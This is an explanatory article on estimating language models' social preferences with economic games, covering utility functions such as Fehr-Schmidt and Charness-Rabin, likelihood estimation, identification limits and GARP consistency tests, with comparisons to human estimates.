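# Estimating the social preferences of language models and testing whether they hold across games

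## Social preferences, the games that reveal them, and what a stable profile would require

A social preference is the weight a person's decisions give to how much other people receive, to the gap between their payoffs and the person's own, or to how they have behaved. Since the early 1980s economists have measured these weights mostly with games in which strangers divide small sums of money. In the last few years researchers have given the same games, as written instructions, to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They fit a utility function to the answers, which is a formula that gives higher scores to the outcomes the model chooses, or chooses more often. They report the fitted numbers as the model's altruism, dislike of inequality or readiness to punish. Researchers disagree about whether those numbers describe anything lasting.

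Economists use the word "preference" in a minimal sense. Camerer and Fehr, in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, use it to mean the choices people make and the trade-offs in them, and they define a social preference as a ranking of ways to allocate money between oneself and others. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) write a self-interested person's utility as U(π_own), which depends only on that person's own payoff, and the utility of someone with a social preference as U(π_own, π_other). The chooser will give up money to help the other person if that person's payoff raises the chooser's utility, and to hurt them if it lowers it. These definitions don't require a feeling of sympathy, and the idea could not be applied to a language model if they did.

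Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games* that anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but a player in a paid game must give up money to look more generous than he is. Payment also discourages careless answers, since a player who picks at random will often miss the outcome he would have liked. In the usual experiment, the players are also anonymous to each other and play only once. Fehr and Charness explain that this removes the hope of a later favour and the worry about reputation, either of which can make a selfish person act kindly. Each game also contains an obvious choice that earns the player the most money, so regular departures from that choice, unlike random slips, count as evidence of a social preference.

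### The games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as £20 and decides how much to give to a stranger. A player who cares only about money keeps all of it. Human dictators give away around 20 per cent on average, according to Fehr and Charness. Because the recipient cannot respond, neither fear nor strategy can motivate the gift, so economists treat its size as a measure of altruism. The dictator game is the simplest elicitation task, meaning a one-shot choice between payoffs in which no other player responds.

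*A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2010) uses a modified dictator game to measure how much a player dislikes being ahead, because the amount given in the standard game does not reveal this exactly. The dictator chooses between two options in each of 21 pairs. One option is always £20 for himself and nothing for the other player, and the other is an equal split that rises in £1 steps from £0 to £20 each. A dictator who switches to the equal split at £12 each will give up at most £8 for equality.

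In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a stranger a division of £20. The stranger, called the responder, can accept it or reject it, and if he rejects it both get nothing. A responder who rejects £3 gives up that money to deprive the proposer of £17. Someone who cared only about his own money would accept, so economists read the rejection as a dislike of being behind or a wish to punish unfairness. Blanco and colleagues had responders answer for every possible offer in advance, which yields the lowest offer each one would accept. The proposer's motives are harder to infer, because an offer of £8 may come from a sense of fairness or from a selfish calculation that the responder would reject £3.

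In the trust game, a sender starts with a sum such as £10 and chooses how much to send to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender sends everything and the receiver returns half, both end with £15; if the receiver returns nothing, the sender ends with nothing and the receiver with £30. Researchers use the amount returned to measure reciprocity, the tendency to value someone's payoff more after kind treatment and less after unkind treatment. They use the amount sent to measure trust, but it could equally be a gift. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that senders lose money on average, which is odd if they see the transfer purely as an investment. The paper describes how to separate the two motives by comparing the amounts sent with the amounts given in a dictator game of identical structure.

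In public goods games, all players face the same choice simultaneously. In the two-player version that Blanco and colleagues ran, each player has £10 and may put any part of it into a common pot. Each player then receives 70p for every pound in the pot, so contributing a pound costs the contributor 30p and gains the other player 70p. If both contribute everything, each leaves with £14; if neither contributes, each keeps £10; if one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends with £7 and the free-rider with £17. Players must weigh concern for the group against the temptation to free-ride. Their choices also depend on what they expect the other player to do, because many people are willing to contribute only if others will.

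The sequential prisoner's dilemma keeps the same four payoffs, reduces the options to cooperate or defect, and lets one player see the other's move before choosing. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can defect and get £17, leaving the first with £7, or cooperate and give up £3 so that both get £14. If the first mover defects, the second mover can defect too, so that both get £10, or cooperate and get £7 while the first gets £17. A second mover who cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection looks like a reciprocator. But someone who simply hates unequal payoffs would do the same, because in both cases that choice gives the players equal amounts.

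The third-party punishment game also measures willingness to punish. A third player watches a dictator game and may spend some of his own money to reduce the dictator's. He loses nothing when the dictator is stingy, and a selfish player never pays to punish.

Games and motives do not match one to one. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) adopts a list from Mei and colleagues that links the dictator game to altruism alone, but the trust game to trust, fairness, altruism and reciprocity. Fehr and Charness call the classic games "a poor tool" for identifying the exact properties of social preferences, though a good one for showing that such preferences exist. Identification here means using the data to distinguish one explanation, or one parameter value, from another, and it is just as difficult when the player is a language model.

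### A language model as the player

Researchers have a language model play a game by describing the game in a prompt. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short prompt for the public goods game. A standing instruction tells the language model that it is a participant alongside three other players. A message then gives the endowment, $20, and the payoff rule, under which each player receives what they keep plus half of everything the group contributes, and asks for an integer with no other text. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) wrote a more conversational dictator game in which a pot of money, $510 in one case, "must be divided between us". The language model names the share it offers to the user, and keeps the whole pot if the user refuses. They also wrote versions that describe the game from outside, in which the language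 model either plays Player A or only advises Player A.

The answer that comes back is a random draw. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out for economists how scores become choices. If token i has score u_i, its probability is

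P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ),

where τ is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less varied. Imagine that only two answers are possible, "10" with a score of 2 and "0" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the language model answers "10" about 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent and at 2 it is 62 per cent, and close to zero the answer is practically always "10". The experimenter picks this number. Choice noise (λ), which says how loosely choices follow a utility function, is a different thing: it is a parameter that the researcher estimates from the answers afterwards.

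One sampled answer is weak evidence of a language model's preferences, so researchers repeat the prompt. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) ran an ultimatum game with pots from 2 to 10 and gave the language models each configuration 100 times at temperature 1. At that temperature the formula leaves the scores unchanged, which is why *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used it for a trust game with 20 language models. If a language model is open-weight, meaning anybody can download its internal numbers, researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of repeating the prompt. Companies that sell closed models hide those numbers, so Buchanan and Foster estimate the probabilities from repeated answers, as they would with people.

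A language model that offers £10 out of an imaginary £20 gives up no money, so the argument for costly choices does not apply, and its answer is closer to a questionnaire response than to a choice in a paid game. This is a concern because, as Cook and colleagues observe, developers train language models to be helpful and inoffensive, which may tilt their answers towards whatever looks fair. Cook and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning reflected some of the experimental literature, and a model that recognises a game may reproduce a known result. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, raise the same concern about classic games in the training text.

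The remaining evidence is the pattern across many choices. Cook and colleagues state that language models do not want anything. They rely on the theory of revealed preference, which lets an economist infer a utility function from sufficiently consistent choices. In human studies, money also supports this inference, but with language models it rests almost entirely on consistency.

A test of whether preferences are consistent must specify whose preferences they are. In a laboratory experiment with people, the subject is a person. With a language model, it could be the weights, the numbers set by training. Buchanan and Foster study something close to this when they look for the default that a language model brings to a choice if its instructions leave the trade-off open. But weights produce no output without a prompt, so the subject could equally be the weights and prompt together. *Benevolent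 Dictators?* (2025) reports dictator games run under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Some language models changed their splits, while others hardly did. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) write 24 different sets of priorities into their prompts and examine each resulting agent separately.

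The subject is better defined as a rule that assigns a probability to every action in each described situation, as in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026), than as a single sampled answer. A hundred answers to one prompt are then a hundred measurements of one subject, and they don't measure variety in a population. Their average can also mislead. If half the answers are £10 and half are £0, the mean is £5, an offer the language model never makes.

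### Three demands on a stable profile

A preference profile is the set of parameters said to describe one language model's social preferences. It might consist of an envy coefficient (α), the utility the model loses for each pound the other player is ahead, and a guilt coefficient (β), the utility it loses for each pound it is ahead itself. A profile can be stable in several senses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

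The weakest requirement is that the choices within one task fit some utility function. In the modified dictator game, a player might choose £9 each over £20 for himself, but then prefer the £20 to £12 each. No utility function that rises when both players get more money can produce that pair of choices. Some people do choose inconsistently. Of Blanco and colleagues' 72 subjects, 11 lacked either a single switching point in this game or a single lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game. For choices from budgets, economists test consistency with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which choices satisfy exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Passing this test shows little on its own, because a player who always keeps everything passes, as does one who always splits evenly, and a short list of choices gives few chances to fail.

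A harder requirement is that the fitted parameters stay the same under changes that don't alter the game. A fresh batch of answers to the same prompt should give the same estimates, within sampling error. Temperature needs more care, because raising it makes the answers more varied. When the answer is a single token, raising the temperature in the formula above flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so α and β should stay the same while the estimated choice noise rises. If the language model writes out its reasoning first, temperature also affects every word of the reasoning, and even the most common final answer may change.

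Dong and colleagues state precisely what stability under rewording requires. They split each described situation into x, everything that bears on payoffs, and z, everything else. In an ultimatum game, x covers the stake, the possible offers, the roles and the consequences of accepting or rejecting, while z covers details such as whether the text calls the proposer "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or "Player A". Behaviour is portable if it depends on x alone, so a portable language model may offer a different share when the stake goes up, but not because the text calls the proposer an employee.

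People do not fully meet this standard either. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) reviews experiments in which changing only the labels affected how people played the prisoner's dilemma and how much they gave in the dictator game. It argues that utility functions must include the language describing the actions as well as the monetary payoffs. A preference estimate fitted under one wording may therefore hold only for that wording.

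The most demanding requirement is that the same parameters explain behaviour in different games. Blanco and colleagues had each subject play four games and tested whether the envy and guilt measured in two of them explained that subject's choices in the other two. Abels and colleagues similarly argue that a useful account of language models' preferences should explain behaviour across distinct strategic settings. The strictest test is predictive transfer, in which a researcher fits the parameters in one game and predicts choices in another without refitting.

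A player with a stable profile can be kind in one game and harsh in another. Fehr and Charness stress that a transfer in the dictator game raises the other player's payoff while a rejection in the ultimatum game lowers it, and that a single dislike of unequal payoffs can explain both. Inconsistency between games is also hard to interpret. Once another player can respond, a choice depends on beliefs and planning as well as preferences. Abels and colleagues warn that cooperation may come from concern for the other player, hope of a return or a mistaken idea of the opponent, and that apparent selfishness may come from not looking far enough ahead. Any two games also differ in wording, so if the estimated parameters change when only the wording does, a mismatch between games cannot be attributed to the games themselves.

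Researchers have proposed three explanations for the choices language models make in these games. The first is that a model has a single coherent social preference, which a few parameters can describe and which stays the same across games. The second is that its preferences are regular within a given context (a particular wording, role or kind of game), but the parameters change when the context does. The third is that the model has no stable preference, and the fitted parameters reflect how the researcher posed the question.

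## Utility functions for social preferences and how they are fitted to choices

All three explanations concern parameters, which researchers estimate using a procedure called structural estimation. They write down a utility function with unknown parameters, collect choices, and find the parameter values that best explain those choices. Researchers can only estimate the motives that the function includes. If it has no term for revenge, they can't estimate vengefulness, and vengeful choices will distort the estimates of the other parameters. Economists devised the three utility functions below to describe people.

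### Inequity aversion

The best-known formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. For two players it is

U = own − α · max(other − own, 0) − β · max(own − other, 0),

where "own" is the chooser's payoff and "other" is the other player's. The α term, for envy, applies only when the chooser is behind, and the β term, for guilt, only when the chooser is ahead. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.3. An outcome of £20 for the chooser and nothing for the other player scores 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 14, while £10 each scores 10. If the chooser gets £5 and the other player gets £15, the score is 5 − 1 × 10 = −5, which is worse than nothing for both. With more than two players, the formula adds up the gaps in each direction and divides by the number of other players, so that envy and guilt do not grow with the size of the group.

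Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. A player with β = 1 would be willing to throw away £1 just to cut his lead by £1, which they find very implausible. They also assume that α is at least as large as β, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead, but they set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up £1 if this costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α pounds, which is £2 when α = 1 and £1.25 when α = 4.

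The formula predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or half in the dictator game. While he is ahead, giving another pound costs him £1 and closes the gap by £2, so his utility changes by 2β − 1. This is a gain if β is above 1/2, so he keeps giving until the payoffs are equal, and a loss if β is below 1/2, so he gives nothing. Beyond the equal split, every further pound changes his utility by −(1 + 2α), so he never gives more than half.

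Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, about 20 per cent gave half, and 60 per cent gave something in between. They call their own prediction "clearly refuted" and suggest replacing the linear guilt term with a curved one, which would allow gifts of 20 or 30 per cent. Most later studies still fit the linear version.

The threshold for a responder in the ultimatum game depends on α. Suppose the proposer offers a share s of the pot, with s below one half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2s and gives him a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives both players nothing and a utility of 0. He therefore rejects any share below

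α / (1 + 2α).

A responder with α = 0 accepts every offer. The smallest share he accepts is 20 per cent of the pot at α = 1/3, 30 per cent at α = 0.75, 33 per cent at α = 1 and 44 per cent at α = 4, and it stays below one half however large α is. Guilt does not affect this threshold, because a responder who gets less than half is not ahead of the proposer.

Given the two thresholds, one person can be both generous and punitive. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6 gives away £10 of £20 as a dictator and turns down £6 of £20 as a responder. The same formula can also produce behaviour that looks inconsistent. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a second mover who defects against a cooperator gets £17 instead of £14 but ends £10 ahead, so he cooperates if 14 > 17 − 10β, or β > 0.3. A person with β = 0.4 should therefore keep everything as a dictator but still return cooperation, because removing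 £1 of inequality costs him 50p in the dictator game and 30p in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Payoff weights and reciprocity

In 2002 Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, wrote a more general formula, in which utility is a weighted sum of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − w) · own + w · other.

The weight w equals ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when the chooser is behind. If the other player has misbehaved, w falls by θ in both cases. The parameter θ measures only negative reciprocity, because the formula does not raise w after kind treatment.

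Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the special case where θ = 0, ρ = β and σ = −α. When the chooser is ahead, own − β(own − other) equals (1 − β) · own + β · other. When the chooser is behind, own − α(other − own) equals (1 + α) · own − α · other, so envy is a negative weight on the payoff of somebody who is doing better. If ρ and σ are both negative, the chooser is competitive and always prefers the other player to have less. If both are positive and ρ is larger, the chooser wants everyone to have more but cares most about whoever has least. Charness and Rabin call these social-welfare preferences.

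Notation differs between sources, which can confuse anyone comparing estimates. Fehr and Charness use α and β for the weights themselves, so an envious person has a negative α in their review but a positive α in the original formula.

Charness and Rabin added terms because, they argued, the standard games cannot show whether people reject ultimatum offers out of envy or retaliation. They therefore designed 29 small games, with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, in which the two motives could lead to different choices. In one game, a person could take 200 units of money and leave the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. The other player had made no choice. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that anyone with α above 1/3 should destroy the money, but none of the 36 people did. When the other player had first turned down an equal split, 9 per cent destroyed it in one game and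 12 per cent in another. These rates are still low, and Charness and Rabin say the comparison is only limited evidence against envy as the cause of rejections.

In another choice, participants could take 400 units for each player, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other. An envious participant, with a positive α, would not choose the second option, because it gives them less money and leaves them behind the other player. About half chose it, which requires σ of at least 1/15 in the weighted formula. But when the other player had passed up an outcome of 550 each to let them make this choice, the share fell from 48 to 7 per cent in Barcelona and from 50 to 18 per cent in Berkeley. The payoffs on offer were identical, so no values of α and β can explain the drop, and the formula needs θ to account for it.

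### Altruism with a variable taste for equality

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether concern for others could be written as an ordinary preference ordering, like a taste for two consumer goods. They used dictator games in which the price of giving varied: a pound passed on might be worth more or less than a pound to the recipient. The formula that they and later Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, fitted to such choices is the constant-elasticity function

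U = [(1 − a) · own^r + a · other^r]^(1/r).

Here a is the altruism weight, between 0 and 1, which sets how much the other player's payoff counts relative to the chooser's own. The exponent r is at most 1 and governs the trade-off between equality and the total. At r = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and the chooser puts money wherever it adds most to that sum. As r approaches 0 the formula becomes a product, own^(1−a) · other^a, and the chooser spends the fraction a of the pot on the other player whatever the price of giving. As r falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller payoff matters, so the chooser equalises the two.

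This function solves the problem of intermediate gifts, which Fehr and Schmidt's straight lines cannot produce. If each pound passed on is worth m pounds to the recipient, the best choice satisfies

other / own = [a · m / (1 − a)]^(1 / (1 − r)).

In the standard game m is 1, and choices made at that single price cannot identify both the altruism weight a and r. A dictator who gives £2 of £10 might have a = 0.33 and r = 0.5, a = 0.20 and r = 0, or a = 0.06 and r = −1. If the experimenter doubles every pound passed on, these combinations predict that the dictator will give £3.33, £2 and £1.50 respectively, so varying the price can distinguish them.

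Fisman and colleagues presented the budgets as graphs, which let them collect many choices from each person. They checked that the choices were consistent with some utility function, then estimated the person's trade-offs from them. Fehr and Charness report that these studies found very large differences between individuals, and that the general population gives more weight to others and to equality than students do.

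The formula never assigns a negative value to the other player's payoff, so it cannot describe rejecting an offer or any other costly punishment. Fitting it to a language model's choices in dictator games therefore does not show how the model would respond to a very low offer.

### From scores to probabilities

A utility function ranks the options, but real choices vary. The usual remedy is to let the probability of each option rise with its score:

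P(option k) = exp(v_k / λ) / Σ_j exp(v_j / λ),

where v_k is the utility of option k and λ is the choice noise. This has the same shape as the formula for sampling temperature, with the researcher's utilities in place of the language model's scores. With Fehr and Schmidt's formula λ is in pounds. If one option is better than another by exactly λ pounds of utility, it is about 2.7 times as likely.

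Consider a dictator with £10 who can give any whole number of pounds, so that the scale runs from £0 to £10 in ten steps. Hold α and λ at 1. The utility of each gift follows from Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and the probability formula turns the utilities into these percentages:

| Gift | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 36.2 | 9.4 | under 0.1 |
| £1 | 24.2 | 11.5 | under 0.1 |
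| £2 | 16.2 | 14.0 | under 0.1 |
| £3 | 10.9 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| £4 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| £5 | 4.9 | 25.6 | 90.5 |
| £6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| £7 | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| £8 to £10, each | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The most likely gift is nothing when β = 0.3 and half when β = 0.6 or β = 2. A β of 2 exceeds Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1, but fitting software can return it unless the researcher imposes that limit.

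Estimation runs this calculation backwards. The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability they assign to the answers that actually occurred. For independent answers it is the product of the separate probabilities, and because such products become tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead:

log L = Σ_k n_k · log P(option k),

where n_k is the number of times option k came up. Values closer to zero are better. Suppose ten answers consist of six gifts of £5, three of £4 and one of £3. The log-likelihood is −28.2 at β = 0.3, −14.6 at β = 0.6 and −16.0 at β = 2. A search over all values of β finds the maximum at 1.03, where the log-likelihood is −9.9 and the formula gives £5 a probability of 63 per cent. The more sharply the log-likelihood falls away on either side of the maximum, the smaller the standard error of the estimate.

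Charness and Rabin used this method on 903 choices, assuming that all participants had the same fixed preferences and chose with some noise. Choosing by coin toss would give a log-likelihood of −626. Pure self-interest with noise gives −593.4, and adding ρ and σ raises it to −527.7. Adding θ raises it to −523.1, a small but statistically significant gain. The estimates were ρ = 0.42 and σ = 0.02, so participants put substantial weight on the payoffs of people who had less than they did and almost none on the payoffs of people who had more. Misbehaviour by the other player lowered both weights by 0.11. Their table prints θ with a minus sign, although their text defines it as positive. The choice noise is about 67 units, or 67 cents in the Berkeley sessions.

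### What the choices can identify

The ten answers above gave an estimate of β = 1.03, which would describe somebody willing to throw away money to reduce his lead. That conclusion depends entirely on holding λ at 1. With λ at 0.2, the same answers give an estimate of β = 0.61 and a slightly better fit.

Below the equal split, each pound given changes utility by 2β − 1, and above it by −(1 + 2α). After division by λ, the choice probabilities depend only on (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, and two quantities cannot determine the three parameters α, β and λ. For example, a large guilt coefficient β with a lot of noise can produce the same spread of gifts up to half the stake as a moderate one with little noise. Raising the stake from £10 to £1,000 does not help, because the probabilities still depend on the same two ratios.

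For β above 1/2, the most common answer is always half, so only the spread of gifts around half can distinguish a moderate β from a very large one. In the table, 26 per cent of gifts are exactly £5 at β = 0.6 and 91 per cent at β = 2. Researchers will attribute this difference to guilt if they fix λ and to noise if they fix β. For a language model, the spread also depends on the sampling temperature the experimenter chose.

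Changing the price of giving makes it possible to estimate β and λ separately. If the experimenter triples each pound passed on, giving £1 closes the gap by £4, and the ratio becomes (4β − 1)/λ. Together with the ratio from the standard game, this determines both parameters. Blanco and colleagues' modified dictator game also varies the price, using a list of choices. A dictator who prefers £12 each to keeping all £20, but prefers keeping all £20 to £11 each, must have a β between 0.40 and 0.45. The list can place any β from 0 to 1 within a band of 0.05, whereas a gift in the standard game, taken at face value, shows only whether β is above or below 1/2. Fehr and Charness note that identifying these parameters requires choices at many rates of exchange between the two payoffs, including some where both payoffs rise or fall together.

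Dictator games are even less informative about envy. The dictator is behind only if he gives away more than half, which he rarely wants to do. With β = 0.3 and λ = 1, the chance of such a gift is 2.8 per cent if α = 0, 0.3 per cent if α = 1 and almost zero if α = 4. A hundred answers would therefore contain about three such gifts if α = 0 and most likely none if α is 1 or 4. A researcher could at best rule out very small values of α, and even this would depend on the assumed noise. Estimating envy requires choices in which the chooser is behind and can reduce the gap.

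The ultimatum game supplies such choices, but they bound α more tightly for some responders than for others. A responder who accepts £6 of £20 and rejects £5 has an α between 0.50 and 0.75. One who accepts £10 and rejects £9 has an α of at least 4.5, with no upper limit, because the smallest share a responder will accept approaches one half as α rises but never reaches it. The average estimated α can therefore depend heavily on the value the researcher assigns to the strictest responders.

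If a language model's answers never vary, the likelihood has no maximum. For example, if the model gives £5 in all 100 trials, raising β or lowering λ always increases the likelihood, so the search never settles on an estimate. The answers still put a lower bound of about 3.5 on (2β − 1)/λ, with 95 per cent confidence. This means β is above 2.26 if λ is 1 and above 0.68 if λ is 0.1. Without an assumption about noise, the answers imply only that β is above 1/2. A published estimate for such a model reflects the limits, starting values or fixed noise level in the researcher's program.

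People whose choices are very consistent can also be the hardest to measure. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had 97 second movers respond to cooperation in 64 games with varying payoffs, most of them prisoner's dilemmas. They could not estimate parameters for 26 of the subjects, because a simple combination of the payoffs and beliefs predicted every choice perfectly. Twelve of these 26 always took the most money and six always cooperated. In simulations, they also found that when the estimated noise was close to zero, the estimated social weight could vary wildly. A language model that behaves with perfect regularity poses the same difficulty, although someone who believes the model has a stable profile may hope to see that regularity.

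Fehr and Schmidt's formula also cannot explain some constant answers. If a language model always gives £3 of £10, for example, its choice is never the best option under the formula unless β is exactly 1/2, when the dictator is indifferent. Fitting the formula still produces an estimate: with α and λ held at 1, the best-fitting β is about 0.58, which gives £3 a probability of only 17 per cent. Anyone who reads the coefficient without checking the fit will conclude that the language model is somewhat averse to being ahead, even though all hundred of its answers contradict the formula.

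A utility function can fit choices well without identifying the motive behind them. A dictator who splits £10 equally might dislike inequality, with β above 1/2. He might be an altruist with a = 0.5. Or he might follow a fixed rule of handing over half, regardless of the final payoffs. The last possibility is serious for language models, because they are trained on a great deal of text about fair division. Tripling the money passed on can distinguish these cases. The inequity-averse dictator passes £2.50, so that both players end with £7.50. An altruist with a = 0.5 and r = 0.5 passes £7.50, because each pound he gives up becomes three for the other player. The rule-follower still passes £5.

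This test can't distinguish the rule-follower from an altruist with a = 0.5 and r = 0, who also passes £5 at any price. To tell them apart, the experimenter could return to the ordinary price and give the recipient £6 at the start. The altruist would then pass only £2, leaving both with £8, while the rule-follower would still pass £5. Each new kind of choice rules out some explanations and leaves others, so a researcher who has used only one game can say which parameters fit but not which utility function is right.

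Noise could also explain cooperation. A selfish player who makes mistakes will cooperate more often when cooperating means giving up only a small payoff, and so will a player with a social preference. Baader and colleagues compared the two explanations for the 70 second movers whose parameters they could estimate reliably. Assuming that each person always made their own more common choice predicted 67 per cent of decisions correctly. A model of selfish players with noise predicted 80 per cent, and adding a weight on the other player's payoff raised this to 89 per cent. That weight was significantly positive for 64 of the 70. This is good evidence that cooperation was more than error, and it depended on observing each person's choices across dozens of payoff combinations. Language models can easily answer that many questions, so a study that uses only one payoff combination unnecessarily leaves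 out the most useful data.

### Human estimates for comparison

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of coefficients that roughly matched results from earlier ultimatum games, rather than estimating it statistically. They set α at 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for 10 per cent, which gives an average of 0.85. They set β at 0 for 30 per cent, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent, which gives an average of 0.315.

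Two decades of statistical estimates followed. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 85 of them from 26 articles in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In July 2022 they reported a mean envy coefficient of 0.426 and a mean guilt coefficient of 0.290. By December they had expanded the dataset to 289 estimates from 40 articles. The revised paper, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, gives means of 0.467 for envy (95 per cent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for guilt (0.266 to 0.396). The earlier means lie inside these intervals, but they differ enough from the later ones that a citation of the human average should specify the version.

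The difference hardly matters for most predictions. One envy coefficient implies that a responder rejects offers below 23 per cent of the pot, and the other implies a cutoff of 24 per cent. But the two guilt coefficients fall on opposite sides of 0.3, the threshold in the sequential prisoner's dilemma above. If second movers choose without noise, one with the earlier average guilt coefficient would defect against a cooperator, while one with the later average would cooperate.

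The type of game matters more than the version. Fehr and Charness cite a further update, with 297 estimates, that separates dictator games from strategic games, in which the other player also acts. Expressed as coefficients, average envy is 0.266 in dictator games and 0.727 in strategic games, while average guilt is 0.387 and 0.214 respectively. A responder with the dictator-game envy coefficient would reject shares below 17 per cent, and one with the strategic-game coefficient would reject shares below 30 per cent. Fehr and Charness suggest that players in strategic games are more likely to see each other as opponents. The higher envy figure would also be expected if retaliation, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no term for, is measured as envy. Either way, a language model's coefficients from a dictator game should be compared with the human dictator-game figures, not the pooled ones.

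The estimates behind these averages also vary widely. In the December version, 57 of the 145 envy estimates were zero or negative. Envy exceeded guilt in only 57 of the 140 cases where a study estimated both, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed it always would. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of selective publication, but correcting for it would lower the envy average to 0.340 and raise the guilt average to 0.400, making guilt the larger of the two.

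The average guilt coefficient may not describe any individual. A person with the average value, β = 0.33, gives nothing as a dictator, yet human dictators give about 20 per cent on average. In Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, the 40 per cent of people with β = 0.6 give half and everyone else gives nothing, which makes the average gift 20 per cent. A language model that always splits the pot equally must have a β above 1/2, which is higher than the human average, but it may be no more averse to being ahead than the 40 per cent of people with β = 0.6.

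## The view that a language model has one coherent social preference

Training could plausibly give a language model one coherent social preference. Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, point to three stages at which human attitudes may enter GPT. The model first learns to predict text that people wrote, then to imitate answers that contractors wrote, and finally to produce the kind of answer that contractors ranked highest. The same trained network then plays every game, so a preference for fairness learned at any stage could affect its choices in all of them.

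Most of the evidence for this view dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. Developers have since replaced these models, so the evidence does not establish how current ones behave.

### Consistent choices from budgets

The case for this view starts with consistency, because choices that contradict each other cannot come from one preference. For example, suppose a dictator has 10 points to divide between herself and a stranger. On the first budget, a point is worth £1 to her and £2 to the stranger, and she keeps £8 and gives the stranger £4. On the second budget, a point is worth £2 to her and £1 to the stranger, and she keeps £4 and gives the stranger £8.

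The two choices are inconsistent, although each looks reasonable alone. On the first budget, she chose £8 for herself and £4 for the stranger. The reverse split, £4 for her and £8 for the stranger, would have required only 8 points, and she could have used the other 2 to raise both payoffs. Her choice therefore shows that she strictly preferred £8 and £4 to £4 and £8. On the second budget, she chose £4 and £8 when £8 and £4 would have required only 8 points, which shows the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with both payoffs is consistent with both choices.

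GARP rules out such circles of any length. If a chain of choices shows that outcome X is at least as good as outcome Y, the chooser must never pick Y from a budget on which X would have left points over. Andrews (2026) sets out the theorem behind the test in *Revealed Rationality*. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices that pass can always be explained by a continuous, increasing and concave utility function.

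GARP gives only a pass or a fail, while the CCEI measures how bad a failure is. The researcher multiplies every budget by a fraction e and counts an outcome as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected outcome cost 8 points out of 10. Once e falls to 0.8, neither choice strictly beats the other, so the CCEI is 0.8. Andrews points out that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected outcome cost exactly the whole budget. Such ties almost never happen when the researcher draws prices at random.

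Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of four domains, the model made a set of 25 decisions, each time spending 100 points on two goods at randomly generated prices. In the social domain, the goods were payments to the chooser and to a randomly matched person. In the other three, they were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, or meat and tomatoes. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and use its best judgement to find the solutions it liked most. Chen and colleagues repeated each set 100 times at a sampling temperature of 0, and ran a parallel experiment with 347 people from a representative American sample.

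In the social domain, 81 of the 100 sets contained no violation of GARP. The mean CCEI was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people. Random choices would not have been this consistent. Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who picked at random along each budget, and 99.9 per cent of them violated GARP.

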